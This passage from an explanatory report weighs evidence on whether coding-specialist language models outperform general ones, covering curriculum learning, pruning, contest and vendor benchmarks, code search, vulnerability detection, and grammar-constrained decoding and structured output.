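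The effect does extend beyond parity, though. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies chains of *k* steps in which a model combines information in the prompt with information learned in training. For example, a prompt might say that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, then ask when John plays. To answer, the model must already know that a quarterback plays football. The proof shows that if the training data contains only the longest chains, either the number of examples or the amount of computation needed grows exponentially with *k*. This result covers a broad class of learning methods often used as a stand-in for gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. If the data also includes shorter chains, either before the long ones or mixed in with them, the requirement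 grows only polynomially.

In practice, a curriculum can greatly reduce the number of training examples needed. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a parity task took about 200 examples with a curriculum and about a million without one.

In all these experiments, the helpful data consisted of easier versions or parts of the same task. Code datasets already contain plenty of such data, from one-line functions to beginners' exercises. The results are therefore a good reason to keep simple code in the training data, but a reason to add ordinary text only if programming depends on something that code doesn't teach well, such as making sense of a vague bug report. Luo and colleagues' larger models predicted code best when trained on code alone, which suggests that code can teach a model at least what it needs for prediction.

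There is some evidence that real language models also learn simple skills before the ones built from them. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters throughout training on 53 simple tasks and 38 combinations of them. One simple task was to turn "run" into "running", and one combination was to turn it into "RUNNING". The models mostly learned the combinations after their parts. They also learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between models, even though one had trained on a code-heavy mix and another mostly on natural language.

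However, Liu and colleagues only observed the order of learning. A combined task is harder than its parts, so the model would probably learn it later even if it didn't build on them. To find out whether the simple skills were necessary, researchers would have to remove them from the training data, as Michaud and colleagues did with parity. The tasks also didn't include programming.

### Cutting a narrow model out of a general one

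If a skill does need broad training, a developer could train a general model first and then remove the parts that the skill doesn't use. This is called pruning, and it works best if different skills use different parts of the network, but often they don't. A single neuron can respond to many unrelated inputs. One explanation is that a network has more features to represent than neurons, so some neurons represent several features.

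Michaud and colleagues tested this on networks trained on two unrelated families of parity skills. They removed neurons one at a time, measured how much the loss on one family's composite skill changed, and then pruned the neurons that mattered least. Performance fell quickly as they pruned, but a further 1,000 training steps could restore it. But in many networks they could also recover some of the other family's composite skill, even after pruning as much as they could while preserving the skill they wanted to keep. The two skills were much more entangled in some networks than in others, depending on the random starting point.

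They got a cleaner separation by training the network further on the wanted skill with a penalty called the group lasso. Training then minimises:

*L* + *λ* · Σ_*g* √(Σ_*i* *θ_i*²)

Here *L* is the loss on the wanted skill, *λ* sets the penalty's strength, *g* runs over the neurons, and the *θ_i* are each neuron's parameters. An ordinary penalty on squared weights gets weaker as the weights shrink, but this one keeps pushing a neuron's weights down as a group until they reach zero. Neurons that contribute little to the wanted skill therefore tend to disappear. After 10,000 training steps with this penalty, the researchers could prune the network more heavily and could no longer recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

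Another way to make a narrow model is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". Michaud and colleagues compared distillation with pruning and training from scratch on classifying even handwritten digits, with a target of 97% accuracy. Pruning reached the target with fewer neurons and less data than the other two methods, neither of which could reach it reliably with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

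The researchers then tried to make a model that specialises in Python by pruning Llama-3.2-1B, a general model from Meta, and training it further on Python files. For a given size and amount of new data, the pruned model reached a lower loss than models trained from scratch or distilled from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. But it had an advantage, because the comparison doesn't count the data Meta had already used to train it. The distilled models started from random parameters, and Michaud and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such models do much better if they are pretrained first. The penalty was also less useful here, since pruning and retraining without it was more efficient.

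After retraining, a Llama model with randomly chosen parts removed did about as well as one with the apparently least important parts removed. In one comparison, both reached a loss of about 1.3, the same as the original model. This could mean that Llama has no separate set of "Python neurons", or that the researchers' quick estimate of importance wasn't good enough to find them. The estimate agreed fairly well with the measured effect of removing individual neurons (a correlation of 0.80), but hardly at all for the channels that carry information between layers (0.05). The experiment shows how to make a smaller Python model, but the researchers didn't test what else the pruned models could still do, so it's unclear whether their abilities were also narrower.

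Jha, an independent researcher, tested this in *Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026), using larger models and removing whole experts instead of neurons. He ran mostly coding data through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, to see which experts contributed most, and deleted the rest without retraining. He then tested the pruned models on versions of the HumanEval and MBPP coding tests. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, so lower is better.

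| Experts kept | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Perplexity on general chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.0% | 77.2% | 5.20 |
| 75% | 89.0% | 75.9% | 5.80 |
| 50% | 89.6% | 72.8% | 12.00 |
| 25% | 78.7% | 65.9% | 30.92 |

With half its experts removed, the model scored about the same on HumanEval+ but 4.5 points lower on MBPP+, and its perplexity on general chat more than doubled. This supports the claim that a narrow model can be smaller, at least for short Python problems. It doesn't show that removing general knowledge makes a model better at coding, because Jha didn't use the freed space to train the model on more code. Random deletion ruined the models here, unlike in Michaud and colleagues' Llama experiment, where retraining could restore lost performance.

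Jha also compared pruning with quantization, which keeps every parameter but stores it less precisely. At the same memory size, the quantized full model did at least as well as the pruned one whenever there was room for 3 bits or more per parameter, and pruning did better only below that. This suggests that general knowledge is not mostly wasted space, because if it were, deleting it should work better than storing everything less precisely.

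Michaud and colleagues think the prospects for narrow AI depend on what makes models general. If generality comes from many separate skills, a developer should be able to extract the ones needed for coding. If it comes from something closer to a single algorithm, it may be hard to make a narrow model that matches a general one. In one experiment, Jha scored experts by how much more they contributed to coding than to general text. This picked out the coding specialists, as he expected, but the more weight he gave to that contrast, the worse the pruned models became. The models also needed experts that were important for every kind of text.

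## Do coding specialists outperform general models?

In 2024, OpenAI built a specialist model for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest in which school students solve six algorithmic problems over two days. By early 2025, one of OpenAI's general models had outperformed it. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three OpenAI systems. The first, o1, is a general model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI made the specialist, o1-ioi, by giving o1 more reinforcement learning on programming problems and adding a hand-built procedure for choosing which answers to submit. The third, o3, is a later general model that ran without this procedure.

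The procedure split each problem into the subtasks that the IOI scores separately, and o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask. The model also wrote test inputs. The software grouped programs that gave the same outputs on all of these inputs, then ranked the groups using a learned scoring function and penalties for failed tests. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants.

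On Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, o1 had a rating of 1673. The extra training raised this to 1807, and the full procedure raised it to 2214, so about three quarters of the total gain came from the procedure. An early version of o3 reached 2724 without that procedure. At the IOI itself, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, near the middle of the field. OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems and the same limit of 50 submissions, and it scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. o3 had learned to do some of the checking itself, often by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its outputs with those of a faster program before submitting the faster one.

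This doesn't mean that specialising was a mistake, because OpenAI had given o3 more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi, and a version of o3 with extra contest training might have scored higher still. But a specialist that beats the general model it came from can still lose to the next general model. For the 2025 contest, OpenAI entered a group of general-purpose models instead of training a special one, and they finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants, The Decoder reported.

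These systems are now old, and developers have since started training contest specialists again. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) trained two of NVIDIA's general Nemotron models on contest problems. With one attempt at a time, the smaller model's score on the IOI 2025 problems rose from 21.7% to 48.5% of the available points. The larger model, which uses about 18 times as many parameters for each token, scored 45.5% before contest training and 50.7% after it. The general model GLM-5.2 scored higher than both, at 66.0%.

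Both specialists were trained mostly to imitate solutions from a general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and both scored below its 55.3% on these problems. When the researchers used GLM-5.2 as the teacher instead, the larger specialist reached 59.4%, still below GLM-5.2's own score.

The researchers entered this last model, unofficially, in the live 2026 contest. Their software had it write 200 programs for a problem, submitted ten, and used the scores to guide the next round. In the fifth and final round, it wrote 1,000 programs. The system scored 535.4 out of 600, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant. It kept to the contestants' limits on time and submissions, but it used up to 760 GPUs.

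This kind of procedure can also help a general model. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) had already used one to reach a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, a general open model. Measuring how much the contest training contributed in 2026 would require running GLM-5.2 through the same procedure as the specialist.

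### Equal scores for less money

Companies that sell coding specialists may claim that a specialist scores higher than the best general models, that it matches them for less money, or that it beats the general model it was built from. These claims are easy to confuse, but a company can be right about one and wrong about the others.

The strongest argument for coding specialists is their cost. Cursor takes the tasks in its CursorBench benchmark from real sessions with its product, and it publishes scores for version 3.1 together with the average cost per task.

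| Model | Score | Cost per task | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, maximum effort | 72.9% | $18.02 | 76 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high effort | 64.3% | $4.37 | 46 |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | $0.55 | 37 |
| GPT-5.5, high effort | 62.6% | $3.59 | 40 |
| Composer 2 | 52.2% | $0.56 | 40 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.9% | $0.87 | 30 |

Composer 2.5 did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on high effort for 15% of the cost. Its 0.6-point lead means little, since Cursor itself warns that small differences may not be statistically meaningful. Fable 5, a general model from Anthropic, scored almost ten points higher than Composer at maximum effort, but each task cost about 33 times as much.

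Most of the saving probably comes from Cursor's lower prices. Cursor calculates the cost of a task from the tokens the model used and the seller's published prices. Composer 2.5 and GPT-5.5 took a similar number of steps, and Cursor lists similar token counts for them, about 15,000 and 13,000. Composer 2.5 was also cheaper per task than Kimi K2.5, the model it was built on, despite taking more steps and using more tokens.

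According to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*, Cursor charges $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens for Composer 2.5. It charges six times as much for a faster variant with the same performance. If every part of the bill rose sixfold, a task on the faster variant would cost about $3.30, close to the $3.59 for GPT-5.5. Customers who accept the standard speed save money, but the lower price doesn't show that a specialist needs less computing power for the same work.

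Cognition makes a similar case for SWE-2 using its own benchmark, FrontierCode, which grades whether a change to a project is good enough for the maintainers to accept. On version 1.1, SWE-2 scored 50.0%, compared with 50.9% for Fable 5.1 and 53.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but Cognition says SWE-2 cost 64% less than Fable 5.1 and about a quarter as much as Astra.

Some of SWE-2's saving may come from taking fewer turns. Cognition penalised cost during training, and at medium effort SWE-2 scored higher than its predecessor, SWE-1.7, while taking 58% fewer turns. Cognition says this is largely because SWE-2 is better at judging which parts of a codebase matter and starts editing sooner. But SWE-2 also has a newer and larger base model, so the improvement may not all come from Cognition's training.

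### Whose benchmark?

Composer 2.5 was level with GPT-5.5 on CursorBench but did much worse than it on a competitor's benchmark. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026), Cognition's post introducing that model, reports that Composer 2.5 scored 25.6% on FrontierCode 1.1 and GPT-5.5 scored 43.0%. The post also reports a smaller gap on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks that neither company created, where Composer 2.5 scored 76.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 84.2%.

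Cursor reports that Composer 2.5 scores 79.8% on SWE-Bench Multilingual, which tests bug fixing in several programming languages, but Cognition reports 71.6%. Cognition's score for GPT-5.5 is 76.8%, so Composer 2.5 is ahead if one uses Cursor's score and behind if one uses Cognition's. Different harnesses or settings could explain the 8.2-point gap between the two Composer 2.5 scores.

Cursor and Cognition both have an interest in the results. Cursor sells Composer and draws the CursorBench tasks from its own product, while Cognition sells the SWE models and competes with Cursor. Either company's model could do well without cheating, because a company that writes a benchmark around the work it cares about will probably train its model for the same work.

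In Cognition's table, SWE-2 also beats the general models on one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, scoring 92.8% compared with 91.4% for Fable 5.1 and 89.9% for GPT-6 Astra. But on the much harder Terminal-Bench 4, SWE-2 scored 27.3%, while Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Astra 57.9%. The older version had become too easy to separate these models, so a lead of a few points on it is weak evidence of how they compare on harder work.

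### Gains over the same base

Comparing a specialist with its own base model removes differences such as size and architecture. On CursorBench 3.1, Kimi K2.5 scored 31.9%, and the two specialists that Cursor built on it scored 52.2% and then 63.2%. On FrontierCode 1.1, SWE-1.7 scored 42.3%, compared with 30.1% for its base, Kimi K2.7 Code. SWE-2 scored 50.0%, compared with 44.2% for its base, Kimi K3.

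Moonshot had already given the base models of SWE-1.7 and SWE-2 a lot of reinforcement learning, so Pan and colleagues see SWE-1.7's gain as evidence against a "post-training ceiling", a point beyond which more training of this kind stops helping. SWE-2 gained about half as much over its stronger base, Kimi K3, but still improved by 4.5 to 5.8 points on each of the four benchmarks that Cognition reported.

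These comparisons are good evidence that extra coding training makes a model better at coding. They don't show that coding training works better than the same amount of broader training, because the base model got no extra training. The difference in training can be large. Cursor says its own training took up 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5.

Some of Composer's gain may also be specific to Cursor's product. If Cursor ran CursorBench in its own harness, where Composer had trained, Composer would have had an advantage over a base model that hadn't trained with those tools. Moonshot's later models have also improved on this benchmark. Kimi K2.6 scored 47.6%, and Kimi K2.7 Code scored 52.7%, level with Composer 2 but at more than three times the cost per task.

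### When the tasks get harder

In October 2026, Cognition released a harder version of its benchmark, with larger tasks and stricter grading. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives eight models' scores on both versions, with each model at its best effort setting. The last column shows each model's new score as a share of its old one.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Share kept |
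|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 80% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 55% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 52% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 48% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 44% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 40% |

SWE-2 fell from third place on the old version to sixth on the new one, but Kimi K3, its general base model, fell even further. SWE-2's lead over Kimi K3 grew slightly, from 5.8 points to 6.2. If SWE-2's training had only prepared it for the old tasks, that lead should have shrunk.

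General models from other companies also lost much of their score. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder kept only 55% and 52% of their scores, not much more than SWE-2. A simpler explanation is that Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, and GPT-6 Astra are much stronger than the rest, and the old tasks were too easy to show the difference. The gap between SWE-2 and the best model grew from less than five points on version 1.1 to almost 22 points on version 2.0.

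Specialisation could still be part of the reason. The new version puts more weight on requirements that the request doesn't state. For example, a user may report a bug in one part of a program when the same bug exists in another part, and a good solution fixes both. Cognition's training may have improved SWE-2's ability to meet such requirements less than broader training would have. To test this, a developer would have to train Kimi K3 again on a wider range of tasks and compare the result with SWE-2.

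### A specialist with broader training

Cognition did something close to this with SWE-2.1, released on 24 November 2026. It started from Kimi K3 again but trained it on a wider range of tasks. The results below are from Cognition. Kimi K3.1 is a newer model, not the one Cognition trained.

| Benchmark | SWE-2 | SWE-2.1 | Kimi K3.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 24.1% | 41.3% | 19.9% | 47.3% |
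| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 24.2% | 50.0% | 59.7% | 65.8% |
| ProgramBench | 17.0% | 44.0% | 31.5% | 65.0% |
| SWE-Atlas QA | 63.7% | 71.0% | 70.2% | 77.4% |
| SWE Marathon v1.2 | 32.5% | 54.9% | 38.8% | 73.1% |

SWE-2.1 did better than SWE-2 on all five benchmarks, and more than twice as well on two of them. If Cognition is right that much of the gain came from broader training goals, then SWE-2's overly narrow training had held it back. This would fit the parity experiments, in which networks learned a difficult skill only when they were also trained on simpler ones.

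However, Cognition changed its training method as well as the range of tasks. In earlier runs, the length of the model's attempts had swung up and down, which made learning unstable. The company reduced these swings and could then train for much longer. It doesn't report a run with the new method and the old tasks, so the gain could have come from better or longer training as much as from the wider range of tasks.

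Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than SWE-2.1 on every benchmark in the table, by 6 points on FrontierCode 2.0 and by 21 on ProgramBench. SWE-2.1 beat one leading general model on one benchmark, scoring 71.0% on SWE-Atlas QA compared with 61.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol.

How SWE-2.1 compares with Kimi K3.1 depends heavily on the benchmark. Its largest lead was 21 points, on FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition created. Kimi K3.1 led by almost ten points on Terminal-Bench 4.1. A company that pays to specialise a model therefore has to expect the next version of the base model to compete with it.

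### Specialist lines that became general

OpenAI used to offer separate Codex models for programming alongside its main series. In March 2026 it combined the two in GPT-5.4, which it describes as its first mainline reasoning model to include the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it chose the name partly to make it easier for customers to choose a model.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.2 (general) | GPT-5.3-Codex (specialist) | GPT-5.4 (general) |
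|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 62.2% | 77.3% | 75.1% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 55.6% | 56.8% | 57.7% |
| GDPval | 70.9% | 70.9% | 83.0% |

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the coding specialist GPT-5.3-Codex scored 15 points higher than GPT-5.2, and the newer general model, GPT-5.4, kept most of that gain. The three models scored close together on SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, and The Decoder called the coding gains in GPT-5.4 "modest". On GDPval, which measures how often a model's work matches or beats that of professionals in 44 occupations, GPT-5.4 scored 12 points higher than GPT-5.3-Codex. Customers therefore got a more useful model overall with little or no loss in coding.

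The Codex model hadn't lost much general ability either. It matched GPT-5.2 on GDPval and scored slightly higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions (92.6% against 92.4%). It did worse on a test of financial analysis (54.0% against 59.5%), so specialising in code seems to have weakened this model in some areas.

Cursor took a different route from coding models toward a general one. It had built its Composer models on Moonshot's open base model, but its next project was a much larger model trained from scratch. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports that the company planned to use ten to twenty times as much compute as for its earlier models and intended the new model to handle more than coding.

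On 8 July 2026, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, which it had trained with Cursor and promoted for finance and legal work as well as programming. Canadian Lawyer's *SpaceXAI collaborates with AI coding startup on legal-focused artificial intelligence model* quotes Cursor as saying that the training used "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", which recorded how people and agents work with codebases and software tools. The training also drew on research papers and other knowledge work, and Cursor used Composer 2.5 to help develop the model. Quartz (2026), citing Axios, reports that Grok 4.5 did not beat the largest recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

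Grok 4.6 followed in August, and Cursor (2026) presented it as an early look at what the two companies could build together. In Cognition's results, it scored 48.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, nearly twice Composer 2.5's score. The larger size and extra compute could explain that improvement even if the broader data contributed nothing.

In both mergers, work on a specialist helped make a general model better at coding. This complicates comparisons between the two kinds of model, because a general model that beats a specialist may owe part of its skill to specialist training. It also gives companies a reason to train specialists even if they don't expect to sell them for long.

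### Where small specialists still win

Large general models are too slow or expensive for some programming tools, and small specialists can do better there, most clearly in code search. A code search system uses an embedding model to turn each query and each piece of code into a list of numbers, then returns the code whose numbers are most similar to the query's. The embedding model has to process every file in a codebase, so a small one can save a lot of computing.

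*Beyond Retrieval* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven embedding models on finding code from a description, finding a description from code, and finding equivalent code in another programming language. The researchers rewrote the contest problems behind the tests to make it harder for models to rely on memory. They scored each model from 0 to 1, with higher scores for putting correct results near the top of the first ten.

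C2LLM-0.5B, a specialist with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 0.603 overall, while the general Qwen3-Embedding-8B, with 16 times as many parameters, scored 0.481. The difference was largest in finding equivalent code, where the specialist scored 0.656 and the general model 0.320. The 8-billion-parameter model was a weak baseline, since the 4-billion-parameter version scored higher, at 0.546 overall, but that was still below C2LLM-0.5B's score.

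Gemini Embedding 2, a general model that Google offers only as a paid service, had the highest overall score, 0.637. Small specialists therefore beat the general models that a developer could download, but not the best general model. All eleven models scored almost zero on short keyword queries, which Xue and colleagues consider the closest to how developers really search.

Code completion also favours small, fast models such as JetBrains' Mellum, so the relevant comparison is with a general model of similar size, not Claude Opus 5.5.

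The evidence on completion is thinner than on search. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) says in its survey of earlier work that specialists, such as DeepSeek-Coder and Code Llama, often do better at completion. A review summarised in *Understanding the Role of Large Language Models in Software Engineering* (2025) found that specialists generally beat general models on software engineering tasks, especially when the models are similar in size and fine-tuned for the task. Both accounts are second-hand, and the models named in the first date from 2023. They make it plausible that a small specialist is still the better choice for completion, but a current test of models matched for size and speed would be more convincing.

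### Mixed results on vulnerabilities

The results are less clear for finding security flaws in code. *LLMs in Code Vulnerability Analysis* (Sultana, Afreen and Eisty, 2026) compared five specialists with general models from the same developers. The models had to find flaws in C and C++ code, judge how serious they were and how hard they would be to exploit, and write repairs.

When the researchers gave the models only instructions or a few examples, the specialists did slightly better on the more complex tasks. On the simpler task of detecting flaws, the specialists CodeLlama and CodeGemma reached F1 scores of 76% and 79% without further training, while the general models Llama and Mistral scored 60% to 64%. The F1 score combines the share of flaws a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

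Fine-tuning on examples of vulnerable code changed the models' ranking. A small version of DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, then had the highest detection score, 93%. Fine-tuning was the most reliable way to improve detection in both specialists and general models, so a developer with suitable examples may gain more from fine-tuning on them than from choosing a specialist.

The pairs weren't evenly matched, however. The specialist Codestral has 22 billion parameters, while its general-purpose counterpart, Mistral, has 7 billion. In the DeepSeek pair, the specialist dates from November 2023 and the general model from January 2025. Either side's advantage could therefore come from size or age. All ten models are also small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence of how SWE-2.1 would compare with Claude Opus 5.5.

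## What happens to reasoning when a model may write only code?

The specialists compared so far can all write prose, so they can work through a problem in words before they change a file. A system with code-restricted output may not allow that. If its software allows only SQL, the model has to produce the query without first writing out its reasoning, unless the developer leaves room for it. Blocking tokens could make the answers worse by skewing the model's choice among valid programs and by preventing it from reasoning in writing. Experiments suggest that losing the written reasoning does more damage.

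### How the mask works

A grammar is a set of rules that defines which strings are valid in a language. To find the tokens it must block, constrained decoding runs a parser over what the model has written so far. The software sets the probability of those tokens to zero, a step known as masking, and scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to one again. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write this as:

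*P_C*(*s_t*) = *P*(*s_t*) / *Z_t* if the grammar allows the token *s_t*, and 0 if it doesn't

Here *P* is the model's own probability for the token, given everything before it, and *Z_t* is the total probability of all the allowed tokens.

A text-to-SQL model choosing its first token might give "SELECT" a probability of 0.5, "WITH" 0.1 and "Sure" 0.4. A query can begin with "SELECT" or "WITH" but not with "Sure", so *Z_t* is 0.6. After masking, "SELECT" has a probability of 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, and "WITH" has 0.17. The system draws one of them, the parser moves forward, and the process repeats until the query is complete.

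A model's tokens don't correspond one-to-one with the symbols of a grammar. One token may contain both a closing quotation mark and a bracket, which are separate symbols in the grammar. A crude mask that allows one symbol at a time would block this token, and the model would have to write the same text with an unfamiliar sequence of tokens. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) reports that such mismatches can significantly lower accuracy. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes a tool that works out in advance which sequences of grammar symbols each token can match.

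### A skewed choice among valid programs

Even a perfect mask depends only on whether some valid ending exists, not on how likely the model is to reach one. Suppose a model can open a program in two ways, and it gives opening A the higher probability even though most of what it would write after A is invalid.

| | Opening A | Opening B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability for the opening | 0.60 | 0.40 |
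| Chance that the model's continuation is valid | 10% | 90% |
| Probability of a valid program with this opening | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Share of outputs under masking | 60% | 40% |
| Share of the model's own valid programs | 14% | 86% |

Both openings can lead to a valid program, so the mask doesn't change their probabilities and A appears 60% of the time. But in the model's own distribution, valid programs have a total probability of 0.42, and those that open with A account for only 0.06 of that. A should therefore appear 14% of the time, and masking makes it more than four times as common.

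Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) produced the same effect with a real model in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked Mixtral, an open general model, for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, and about 90% of its outputs did. They then imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the five-digit strings starting with 1. Under the mask, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1. The model was about equally likely to start with either digit, and once it had written a 0, the mask forced it to write four more.

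Park and colleagues' remedy, grammar-aligned decoding, aims to produce each valid program as often as the model's own probabilities imply. It multiplies each token's probability by *c*, the chance that the model would end up with a valid program if it wrote freely after that token. In the table, *c* is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, whereas ordinary masking treats it as 1 for both. Calculating *c* exactly would mean adding up every possible continuation, so their algorithm, ASAp, estimates it. ASAp starts as ordinary masking, records how much probability the mask removed along each path, and lowers its estimates of *c* as samples accumulate.

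ASAp can be very slow, and it doesn't reliably give better programs. On one small synthesis problem, 1,588 of its 2,000 samples were correct, compared with 12 under ordinary masking. On another, it produced 69 correct samples and masking produced 363. Overall, the two methods solved nearly the same problems. Restoring the model's original probabilities only helps if they favored the correct program.

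Newer methods try to avoid the repeated sampling. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) describes a correction learned from 1,000 unmasked samples per grammar. *GrammarRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to adapt the model to its grammar. On one task, the trained model scored about 0.55 in a single pass, compared with 0.34 for greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely allowed token.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking never makes a correct answer less likely, provided the grammar allows that answer and the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same. This is compatible with the result of Park and colleagues, which rests on a different comparison. Suppose the correct programs in the example above are the valid ones that open with B. Without a mask, the model writes a correct program 36% of the time, and most of its failures don't parse. Masking raises the rate to 40%. But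 if a developer let the model write freely and discarded invalid programs until it produced a valid one, that program would be correct 86% of the time, after 2.4 attempts on average. Developers still use masking because almost every free attempt may be invalid when the grammar is strict and the program is long.

### Room for working

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) examines the limit on what a model can compute when the grammar allows only a final answer. This limit would remain even with a perfectly unbiased mask.

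A model might be asked whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. If a grammar allows only the answer, yes or no, the model writes a single token. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, runs through a fixed number of layers once for each token it writes, so it gets only one pass to find the answer, however large the map is. If it is allowed to write notes first, it can list the streets it has followed, read the list back, and continue from there.

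Computer scientists describe this limit with a complexity class, a set of problems that a given kind of machine can solve. The class here, TC⁰, contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose parts each output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1. These circuits may get wider as the input grows, within limits, but their number of layers stays fixed. Earlier work had shown that a transformer writing one token can do no more than such a circuit. The route problem is among the hardest in another class, NL, which most researchers believe contains problems outside TC⁰. If they are right, no transformer can solve the route problem for maps of every size in one token. But for any step-by-step procedure of reasonable length, some transformer can carry it out if it may write a token for each step.

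The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, numerical precision that grows only slowly with the length of the input, and a grammar that allows a finite set of outputs. It also assumes that the two classes differ, which no one has proved. Because the proof concerns inputs of unlimited length, it can't show how often a real model would fail on a map with twenty streets.

The assumption of finite outputs matters most for coding models. The theorem covers a system that must choose one command from a fixed menu, but not one that may write any Python program, because Python programs have no maximum length. Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether a similar result holds for grammars with infinitely many outputs. A model that can write Python can also solve the route problem by writing a short program that searches the map. The computer that runs the program will take as many steps as the map requires.

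For other cases, Banerjee and colleagues suggest adding a reasoning section to the grammar before the answer, which keeps its original format. Their algorithm, also called CRANE, lets the model write freely until it produces an opening marker, then applies the mask until the closing marker. They tested it on GSM-Symbolic, a set of math word problems that have variables instead of numbers and formulas as answers. The table shows their results averaged over nine models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

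| Method | Correct formulas | Valid syntax |
|---|---|---|
| No mask, no reasoning | 27.0% | 86.0% |
| Mask, no reasoning | 28.3% | 96.2% |
| Reasoning, no mask | 31.6% | 88.9% |
| CRANE (reasoning, then mask) | 36.7% | 93.7% |

The mask slightly raised the accuracy of models that would have answered without reasoning anyway, because fewer formulas had syntax errors. Masked models did worse than unmasked ones only when the unmasked ones could reason first. CRANE, which combines free reasoning with a masked answer, did best.

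Two of the nine models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, were coding specialists. Each gained only 3 points from CRANE over writing the formula directly without a mask, while the other seven gained between 9 and 19. Perhaps their training had already taught them to go straight from a description to a formula. If so, a coding specialist would lose less than a general model when it can't write prose, but two models on one test are too few to establish this.

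### The dispute over structured output

Most experiments on restricted output use JSON, a format for storing data in named fields, rather than a programming language. The best known, *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), tested five models on tasks such as math word problems and joining the last letters of four names. The models answered in ordinary prose, under written instructions to use a format, or in "JSON mode", a stricter setting that model providers offer. They generally reasoned worse in structured formats, and worst in JSON mode.

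One of their own findings suggests that JSON mode hurt performance partly because the model didn't work through the problem first. On the last-letter task, every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model gave its answer before writing any reasoning. On classification tasks, where the model only has to choose from a list, JSON mode was competitive with prose and sometimes better.

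Kurt, who works for .txt, a company that sells software for structured output, objected in *Say What You Mean* that the comparison was unfair. One of the JSON-mode prompts told the model that it "must use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. Tam and colleagues also used a second language model to extract the answers, and it found many in prose replies that a simple text search would have missed. In one set of recorded replies, the search found the right answer 35% of the time and the second model 57%.

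Kurt reran three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, and structured output scored slightly higher on all of them. On the last-letter task, the model scored 73% when he only asked for JSON and 77% when he enforced it, a difference of about six questions out of 150. His structure also required the answer to be exactly four capital letters, which rules out many mistakes. An independent blog post, *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, calls his rebuttal "very compelling" but doesn't accept his conclusion that structure is harmless.

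Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic puzzles, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when a mask also enforced it, so about 70% of the loss came from the request alone. The mask did raise the share of correctly formatted replies from 56% to 92%.

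Asking for a structured reply seems to lower accuracy by changing how much a model writes. Structured replies were usually shorter than free ones, by a median of 162 tokens, and right answers became wrong most often where the length changed most. Most of the loss in accuracy disappeared when the researchers let a model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second step.

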